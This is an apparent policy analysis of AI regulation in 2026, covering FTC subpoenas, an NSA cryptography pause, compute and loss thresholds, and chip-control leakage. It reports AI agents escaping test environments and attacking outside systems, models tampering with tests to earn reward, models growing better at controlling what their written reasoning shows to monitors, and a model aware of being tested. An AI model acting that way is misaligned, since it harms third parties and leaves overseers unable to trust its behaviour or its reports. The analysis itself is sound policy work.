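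Authorisation keeps the ban in force for everyone else, but that includes competent testers whom ministers do not choose. Its success will depend on how many faults the authorised testers find and how quickly developers fix them.

### The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the agency also wanted marketing material.

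Much of what the public knows about these incidents came from the companies. Each had reported that its agents escaped a testing environment and carried out cyberattacks (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). In August, OpenAI also acknowledged in a report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A lawyer suing OpenAI could use that admission against it. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws the day before the FTC's demands became public, but nobody has shown that the lawsuit or the demands relied on the August report.

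The FTC has good reasons to investigate. The agents broke into the systems of people who had never agreed to take part in a test, and customers may have relied on what the companies said about safety. If publicly disclosing an incident brought immunity, a developer could harm outsiders, publish a report and avoid liability. A demand for documents is not a penalty, and it can reach internal records that a company would never volunteer.

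Legal risk could make future incidents harder to find. Anthropic found its incidents by searching old test records, and its managers now have a reason to consult lawyers before ordering another search. Lawyers might advise a narrower search or tell engineers to put less in writing. The FTC also reportedly plans to send demands for information to third parties. METR would be an obvious recipient because it has reviewed both companies' safeguards. It sees only what companies agree to show it, and a developer might show it less if it expected the files to reach a regulator.

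So far, these harms are predictions. METR published its most detailed review of Anthropic in November, after the demands went out, although the companies may have arranged the access earlier. Both developers also told the government during 2026 about weaknesses they had found in encryption, but reporting faults in other people's systems carried far less legal risk. If companies disclosed fewer incidents, that would not confirm the predictions, because their models might have become safer. A rise in the share of incidents that outsiders discover first would be stronger evidence that legal risk deters disclosure.

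The agency could reduce the danger without dropping the investigation. It could say publicly that prompt reporting and thorough searches will count in a company's favour, and seek an evaluator's records only when the company fails to supply the information.

### The request to pause cryptography research

While testing unreleased models in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and both companies told the US government. The National Security Agency (NSA) then asked them to pause this research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. This account comes from unnamed sources in a New York Times report, which Faisal (2026) summarises in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*,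 also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether every company complied. He adds that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work.

The companies could presumably refuse a request that isn't legally binding, but they may treat it much like an order given what the government has already done. Anthropic had already lost the use of two models to a government order in June, and VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several other models.

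In November, OpenAI's research chief told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break encryption, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. Some of OpenAI's work on the subject continued, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*. No outlet has reported whether the instruction followed from the NSA's request, and the company may have acted out of its own caution.

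Anthropic and OpenAI defended their testing in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, saying that they want to know what a model can do before they release it and that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. They did not mention a pause, and according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the statement appeared to signal that the tests were continuing. The companies have restricted access to the findings, tightened security and kept their methods secret. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

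*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) makes the fullest argument against slowing down. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies, but she distinguishes caution about publishing a discovery from slowing discovery itself. People trust encryption because it has survived attempts to break it, and she doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical idea. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The events give her argument some support, because if two companies found weaknesses separately within months, a third could do the same.

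A pause would still make sense if theft were likely enough. Suppose a widely used system has an undiscovered weakness, and a hostile government has a 40% chance of finding it on its own within two years. If an American company finds it first, defenders can replace the system soon enough to cut that chance to 20%. But spies might steal the company's finding before the replacement is ready.

| Chance of theft | Chance that the hostile government can use the weakness |
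|---|---|
| No American research | 40% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 30% | 44% |

With these numbers, a pause helps only if the chance of theft is above 25%. Nobody outside the companies and the agencies can estimate the real chance, so outsiders cannot judge from public evidence whether the request was wise. If the companies can bring the chance well below 25% through better security, research becomes safer than a pause.

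The answer may also differ between old and new encryption. On December 2 the NSA and two other US agencies said that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, but urged a fast upgrade to newer methods. Defenders already have this warning, so finding one more weakness in the old methods would probably add little. Testing the replacements is more useful, because a fault is easiest to fix before everyone has adopted the new method. In July, for example, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed new method for digital signatures, without affecting any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted that month, thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at such attacks. A request limited to attacks on encryption already in use would have preserved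 much of this benefit.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) writes that, as he understands it, experts who know the details have agreed to keep silent, which leaves everyone else to guess which systems are weak. People are already guessing, and he fears that a rushed upgrade will cost more and knock important systems offline. A group of more than 20 cryptographers, quoted by thezvi in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, has asked AI companies to share what they tried and which systems resisted attack. Publishing the failed attacks would help defenders choose replacements, though it could also show attackers which systems to skip.

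### Rules that produce research

Legal duties can also create evidence that nobody would otherwise collect. In June 2021 the US road safety regulator ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Within a year it had published data on 392 crashes with driver-assistance systems and 130 with more fully automated vehicles. The data did not include miles driven, so investigators could not use them to tell which vehicles were safest, but they did have a list of cases that they had lacked before.

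California's SB 53 puts similar pressure on frontier developers by setting deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, which makes concealment less likely to succeed. Requiring developers to give outside researchers access could add more pressure. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges the largest online platforms to give data to researchers approved by regulators, even if the platform dislikes the research question. METR has no such right at AI companies. While preparing records for METR, Anthropic found an incident that its own search had missed, and a compulsory review might reveal missed incidents at a developer that would never invite one.

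A duty to report misses any incident the company has not found. SB 53 leaves each large developer to describe in its own framework how it will identify incidents, so a company that searches less may have less to report. Legislators could close this gap by requiring a minimum search, treating companies leniently for what it finds, and reserving the heaviest penalties for those that skip the search or hide the results.

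## How a rule can regulate the wrong models

A law aimed at dangerous AI models has to define which models it covers, but nobody can measure a model's danger directly, especially before the model exists. Legislators therefore use a measurable stand-in, such as the amount of computation used in training. When the stand-in is a poor guide to danger, the law burdens harmless models and misses dangerous ones.

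Suppose developers release 200 models, ten of them dangerous. A low threshold covers 60 models, including nine of the dangerous ones, and a high threshold covers 15, including six. Each needless review costs $2 million, and each dangerous model that isn't reviewed causes $50 million of harm on average. The low threshold then costs $152 million (51 needless reviews and one missed model), and the high one costs $218 million (nine needless reviews and four missed models). The high threshold would be cheaper if each missed model caused less than $28 million of harm. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while replacing it with a measure that better predicts danger could reduce both.

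### Why laws count computing

Before a training run starts, a developer can calculate how much computing it will use from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Officials can check that figure against the computing bill. Tests of a model's capabilities, however, can't begin until the model exists. For years the models trained with the most computing were also generally the most capable, so the amount of computing seemed a fair guide to danger as well as a convenient one.

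The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the model's developer then has extra duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

SB 53's definition counts the computing used for the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change the developer makes. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success.) So a developer can't escape the rule by splitting one large run into several small ones. But the definition doesn't mention the computing spent on experiments or on using one model to write training data for another, and both can make the final model more capable.

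Governor Newsom vetoed California's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 largely because it selected models by size rather than risk (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*). In a report he then commissioned, experts accepted computing power as an initial filter but said that it does not capture a model's actual risk or its effect on society (ZDNet Korea, *무산된 SB 1047, 부활하나"…캘리포니아, AI 외부 규제안 다시 꺼냈다*). SB 53 kept the computing threshold but attached lighter duties to it.

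### How a fixed number ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind funded, combined the results of many tests into one scale to compare models across several years. It estimated that the computing needed for a given ability falls to about a sixth each year, a somewhat faster decline than earlier research had found.

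At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The compute it needs will drop below the EU's threshold after about 15 months, or about 25 months if efficiency only triples each year.

Meanwhile, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that the largest training runs grew by a factor of four to five each year over the previous decade. The table shows where a threshold of 10^26 would have to move under each trend, assuming the largest runs grow by a factor of 4.5 each year.

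| Years after the law | Threshold that still catches the same ability | Threshold that keeps up with the largest runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^27 |

A regulator targeting a known danger, such as a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, has to keep lowering the threshold because training a model with that ability takes less and less compute. If the aim is instead to watch the newest models for dangers nobody has seen yet, the threshold has to keep rising. After two years the two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 700, so a number fixed in a statute will soon be wrong for at least one of these purposes and probably both.

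Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models a fixed threshold would cover. They projected that the total computing power available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, then divided it among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023.

| Threshold | Public models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
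| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

An agency set up to oversee two models could become responsible for 81, many of them old or unremarkable by then. The forecast of 81 misses some models because its database leaves out less notable ones, but it also counts models sold only in places where EU and US rules don't apply. It also depends on outsiders' estimates of how much computing each developer used, and those estimates now look doubtful.

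There was already a sign in 2025 that the amount of computing used to train a model was becoming a less reliable guide to its ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less computing in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than the less capable GPT-4.5 before it. A threshold based only on pretraining and set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

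### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many had taken far fewer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributes this to better algorithms, which he says have contributed more to recent gains than bigger training runs have. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run.

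According to a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figures include reinforcement learning. That would make them roughly comparable with the total that SB 53 counts. But "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the same discussion that the largest models, such as Fable, may still have used more.

Training one model with more than 10^26 operations makes a company a "frontier developer" under SB 53, and Anthropic's revenue puts it in the class with the heaviest duties. However, the law requires a published report only for a new model that is itself above the threshold, so a covered company could release a very capable smaller model without one. If Kaplan is right about the future, a new developer could reach the frontier without ever coming under SB 53, however much money it made.

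According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish said Anthropic had supported 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point but has proposed a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because he believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. This is some evidence against a self-serving motive, but outsiders can't check his claim while other developers keep their figures secret, and Anthropic already publishes much of what the law would demand.

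By the efficiency estimate above, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would restore today's coverage for about 15 months. It would also cover much smaller projects. At the prices used earlier for a run of 10^26, a run of 10^25 costs about $14 million, so start-ups would depend more on the exemption for companies with low revenue.

McCandlish also said that the 10^26 threshold had left the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models outside the rules. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) confirms that SB 53 did not cover the attack, but the threshold may not be the reason. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026) points instead to the law's definition of a reportable incident, which generally requires death, injury or an actual catastrophe. A break-in that hurts nobody can fall outside that definition whatever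 the size of the model, so lowering the threshold alone would not have solved the problem. In November, recommendations prepared under Newsom's order included wider incident reporting, according to *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026).

### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

If efficiency gains make computing an unreliable measure, a natural alternative is to measure what the training achieved. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one such measure in November 2026 in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A pretrained model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Pretraining loss is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity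 expresses the same quantity on a different scale.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. When the loss fell to about 0.76, OpenAI's models began producing major results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, although he doesn't know what they will be.

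He wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and to stop at each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to go on. Loss reflects efficiency gains that don't show up in the amount of computing used. Unlike an ordinary benchmark, it stays informative once models get nearly every question right. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which gives some warning of abilities that no existing test covers.

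So far this is a proposal for an industry standard, but legislatures could copy it, as they copied the companies' safety frameworks. Kaplan's reply therefore also applies to what a law should measure.

### Why a limit could stop the weaker model

Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect what happens after pretraining. The scores below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his article. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

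| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text, barely changed from GPT-4o to o3, but the capability score rose by 22 points because OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach the later models to reason through problems in steps. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A rule against any model with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

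The scores come from a company arguing its case, and Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in their public one. That doesn't affect the comparison between two OpenAI models. Pachocki admits that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without reducing the loss, and he never proposed using loss alone. But in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just below that level would have permitted nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

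The figures in the table are also hard to compare. Claude's look about three times better than OpenAI's, but the companies measured them on different text, and OpenAI used its own internal code. A limit for all developers would require testing their models on the same material, which none of them had trained on, and adjusting for the different tokens that each company's models use.

### Goodhart's law

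A measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to control its value. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. A school's exam results may be a good guide to its teaching, but if the government ties the school's budget to them, the school has a reason to teach mainly what is on the exam.

Pretraining loss is unusually easy to distort, because no customer pays for it. Kaplan lists ways to make the loss worse without weakening the finished model. A developer could change how quickly it shrinks the model's adjustments near the end of training, add a second training goal, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. This need not be deliberate cheating, since a developer choosing between two equally good methods would have a reason to prefer the one with the worse loss.

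A capability score is harder to lower, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or misreport the result, and an auditor has a fair chance of catching a false report. The score may still be too low, because a model that recognises a test might behave differently during it.

Computing thresholds also give developers a reason to stay just below them. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations could trim it to 9.9 × 10^25 and lose very little. It could also spend more on experiments or better training data, which SB 53's definition doesn't clearly count. Some of those changes would reduce the computing used to train the model without making it less dangerous.

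### How a limit could raise the risk

Kaplan's most serious objection to limiting pretraining is that it could backfire. A developer that reaches the limit could take a smaller, cheaper base model and train it with much more reinforcement learning. The developer might even move ordinary text prediction into that later stage, where it wouldn't count toward the limit.

Reinforcement learning is also dangerous because a model learns whatever the reward favours. If a programming exercise rewards passing tests and the model passes by tampering with them, training will reinforce the tampering. Anthropic runs thousands of these exercises, so some will have faults, and more intense training gives a model more opportunity to exploit those faults. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), the company has evidence that faulty exercises contributed to some of its recent incidents.

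Kaplan supports the argument with automated audits of four Claude models that went through later training at about the same time. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour.

| Model, from smallest to largest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The larger the base model, the better it behaved, but this only weakly supports the claim that a limit would be dangerous. The claim is about the amount of reinforcement learning, while the four models differ in base size. Testing it would require a separate experiment that varies the amount of reinforcement learning and holds the base constant. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and notes that Fable 5.2 was the most aware of being tested, which may partly explain why it behaved well.

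OpenAI has a reason to fear the opposite course. Developers monitor many models by reading the reasoning they write out while working, and OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Kaplan accepts this, and reports that one of Anthropic's models had become better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning on request. He expects the monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch, but nobody has shown whether they will keep up, so legislators who limited only one stage of training would be relying on a guess.

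### Thresholds as a first filter

These failures are a strong argument against using a single compute threshold to decide which models are safe, but a much weaker one against using it to decide which models to examine more closely. A university group or a small business can tell at once that it is far below 10^25 operations, without hiring a lawyer or running a test. A false alarm does little harm if it leads only to a short examination.

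Adding a cheap screening step can make a lower threshold less expensive than a higher one. Median forecasts for the end of 2028 put 81 models above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25. If full testing costs $2 million per model, testing all 81 would cost $162 million. Officials could instead screen all 165 for $50,000 each and fully test the most capable third, which would cost about $118 million and cover twice as many models. This works only if the screening is good enough to pick out the dangerous ones.

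A filter still misses whatever falls below it, and it needs regular adjustment.

### Keeping the measure up to date

The simplest fix is to let officials change the threshold. The European Commission can amend the one in the AI Act. It can also designate a model below 10^25 operations as posing a systemic risk, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose one. These case-by-case decisions correct both kinds of error if officials learn about the model in time. In California, a state department must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions each year from 2027, but changing them takes a new law. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a one-year delay leaves the threshold six times too high for any particular ability. However, officials with more freedom may use it badly or under pressure from the industry, and developers can't plan around a threshold that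 might change in the middle of a training run.

A threshold could instead rise with the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning considered one that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, and their median forecast was that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This would keep an agency's workload manageable, but it would exempt a model that matched last year's dangerous one with much less compute. Officials would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret.

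Capability tests come closest to measuring what the law is meant to regulate. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Amodei also prefers limits based on capability, with a public authority setting the levels, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. He hasn't said what the levels should be, so start-ups and developers of freely downloadable models can't yet tell whether his rules would cover them. Tests of a finished model also come late, because the developer has already trained the model and may already be using it internally.

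California's expert panel favoured combining several criteria, including benchmark results and the number of commercial users, and updating them as the technology changes, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. User numbers are a good guide to how widely a fault would spread, but a poor measure of the danger posed by an unreleased model or one that a single criminal could misuse.

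The remaining option is to regulate the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model's characteristics make a poor legal target because powerful systems now combine several models with other software, and part of their ability comes from the computing used to run them. A rule for companies could apply to any developer that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research and computing. Kaplan's disclosure strengthens this case. He still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, training data and reinforcement learning. A company's total computing could therefore remain informative even after the size of its largest run no longer is.

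Spending is also harder to disguise than pretraining loss, since it appears in accounts that investors and tax authorities examine. A company-level rule would cover everything a large developer does, so legislators would have to exempt its harmless products from the more expensive duties. The rule would also miss a small company that removed the safeguards from a freely available model for a few thousand dollars. A regulator would need a power like the European Commission's to designate a particular model, or ordinary laws against the harmful use, to reach that company.

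## How restrictions can move dangerous development elsewhere

A rule that covers the right models can still fail if the restricted work moves to places, companies or methods that the rule does not reach. This movement, called leakage, reduces the rule's benefit, and if the work becomes more dangerous when it moves, the rule can increase the risk.

### How much leakage makes a rule backfire

Call the total risk from a country's AI projects 1. A new rule cuts the risk of the projects it covers by a fraction *r*, but a share *m* of the projects moves somewhere else, where each is *k* times as dangerous as before. The projects that stay carry a risk of (1 − *m*)(1 − *r*), and those that leave carry *mk*. Subtracting both from 1 gives the net reduction in risk:

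*r*(1 − *m*) − *m*(*k* − 1)

The first part is the gain from the projects that stay, and the second is the added danger from those that leave.

Suppose a licence cuts the risk from the work it covers by 30% (*r* = 0.3), and work that moves beyond its reach becomes 1.5 times as dangerous as it was before the licence (*k* = 1.5). If a fifth of the work moves (*m* = 0.2), the licence cuts total risk by 24% through the work that stays, but the work that moves adds 10%, so total risk falls by 14%. Total risk is unchanged when *m* = *r*/(*r* + *k* − 1), which here is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. If more of the work moves, the policy backfires, and total risk rises by 10% if half of it moves.

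| Cut in risk for work that stays | Danger elsewhere, compared with before | Share that must move to cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | the same | 100% |
| 30% | 1.5 times | 37.5% |
| 30% | 3 times | 13% |
| 60% | 1.5 times | 55% |
| 60% | 3 times | 23% |

A stricter rule can lower total risk even if more work moves elsewhere, but it also gives developers more reason to leave. If work elsewhere is 1.5 times as dangerous as work at home was before the rule, a rule that cuts the risk from the work that stays by 60% but drives away 60% of all work raises total risk by 6%. A rule that cuts the risk from the work that stays by 30% and drives away only 10% of all work lowers total risk by 22%.

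Only movement that the rule causes counts as leakage. Growth at a foreign laboratory that would have happened anyway belongs in the baseline. Users who switch to a foreign model because of the rule count as leakage, even if no laboratory moves.

### What limits movement

Frontier development is hard to move because it needs so many chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. An American developer that left to escape a safety rule would struggle to find comparable computing power, and US export rules could restrict what it took with it. Staff also have a reason to stay near the chips. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that a Shanghai investor worries top Chinese engineers might leave the country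 if computing power runs short.

The need to keep customers also discourages companies from moving. A law can cover everyone who sells in a country, as the GDPR does, so a company that moves its laboratory abroad escapes the law only if it also stops selling there. Giving up the American market would be expensive for an American developer. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI.

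These limits constrain deployers much less. A start-up that adapts someone else's model needs few chips, and it can replace an American model with a Chinese one whose weights are free to download. Leakage is therefore likely to be small for frontier training but larger for the use of finished models.

When restrictions move AI work elsewhere, the danger depends on how capable the models there are and what safeguards they have. In July 2026, the British and American governments' testing bodies examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off the American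 models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the versions sold to the public keep them on. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses. But for dangers that only the most capable models pose, such as escaping human control, moving work to a weaker developer could lower the risk.

### What American chip controls did

The best evidence on leakage comes from US controls on AI chips, because researchers can estimate how many chips got past them. These controls target foreign development directly, so leakage here means Chinese developers get computing power by other routes.

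The United States restricted exports of all advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it also restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted that restriction in July, and in December President Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200 to China.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. (The H100 is a common unit for comparing chips.) One estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 were diverted or went missing, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. Another is based on the number of sellers in China's grey market and how much each sold. The two roughly agree, but the 90% interval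 runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Smuggling appears to have tripled between 2024 and 2025, partly because tighter rules made it more profitable.

Chinese companies also rented advanced chips in other countries, which was generally legal. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that 24% of China's AI computing power comes from this remote access and 22% from smuggled chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. Without the rented chips, the smuggled share would be 29%, close to Epoch AI's figure.

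In a third leak, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC produced about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations, for a company that was secretly buying them for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that the dies had as much computing power as about a million H100s, which is more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggled chips.

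Even with these leaks, China remained short of computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the country's total supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026, including rented chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million in 2026 and Huawei 880,000. Much of Huawei's output has depended on foreign parts, including the TSMC dies and Korean memory. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

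On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted access to the rented chips by requiring overseas data centres to get a licence before supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. Tencent warned within days that its next models would take longer, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Zhipu missed the planned November release of its GLM-5.5 model. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with Moonshot, who told Reuters that the time between the company's major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing. Middlemen may find other places to rent, such as Japan or Kazakhstan, and data centres already serving Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027 to get permission to continue. The long-run effect is therefore unknown, but the early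 disruption suggests that rented chips were hard to replace quickly.

### The effect on Chinese models

Chinese models stayed close behind American ones despite the controls. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, they have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind.

Other measures showed a closer race. The Stanford AI Index described the performance gap as "effectively closed" after the leading American model's advantage fell to 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models at one kind of programming. Kimi K3 also ranked third in the world on another index that month, but newer American models had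 pushed it down to ninth by mid-September, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

The gap has since widened. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives scores of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one in November, though a recent change in the index's methods slightly disadvantaged Chinese models. The new rule on data centres cannot explain much of this, because models released by then had finished most of their training before the rule took effect.

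A steady gap between American and Chinese AI could mean that the controls stopped Chinese developers from catching up, or that they made little difference while both countries improved at a similar rate. Chinese researchers' accounts of their own work favour the first explanation. In January 2026 the founder of Zhipu said the gap might be widening, and the head of Alibaba's Qwen models put the chance that any Chinese company would leapfrog OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less. Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can't beat America without better chips* reports that both worked with far less computing power than their American rivals. Chinese developers have some interest in complaining about chips, but they also have a reason not to exaggerate, because predicting that they will stay behind could put off investors.

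### The cost to American suppliers

The fullest study of the cost to American companies comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers had been placed on a restricted list with similar, unaffected suppliers. The affected suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5%, an average loss of $857 million in market value per company and $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell, and banks tightened lending to them. Over the next three years, these suppliers did not find replacement customers at home or in friendly countries.

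The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared those companies might pass the goods on. The restricted Chinese companies found new suppliers in China and bought more from existing suppliers in other countries. For example, they bought more chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML until the Netherlands, under American pressure, restricted those sales several years later. A control that covers only one country's suppliers can therefore move business to companies in allied countries.

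The study is good evidence that export controls hurt suppliers, but it covers restrictions on hundreds of Chinese companies and universities in many industries, and most of its data come from before the AI chip controls. It is a poor guide to what Nvidia loses today, when American demand for its chips is strong. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) uses an economic model to show how losing China altogether could lower American chipmakers' revenue and, over time, reduce the research that keeps them ahead. The current controls are less strict than the complete break it models.

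### A preserved lead or faster self-reliance

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power decides who leads in AI, and that China cannot make enough of it. David Feith told Congress in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei's weakness is a reason to keep the controls. Controls on chipmaking equipment may matter most. Without the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, Chinese factories cannot fit as many transistors on a chip, however much Beijing spends.

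Critics argue that the controls gave China a motive to make for itself what it would otherwise have bought abroad. In May 2024 Beijing announced a $47.5 billion chip fund, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. CEPA's *US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* cites research finding that earlier controls, from 2007 to 2019, led Chinese companies to produce more high-quality innovations. A scholar who advises the Chinese government told The Straits Times that he would rather see the latest curbs as a "window period to grow ourselves" than complain about them.

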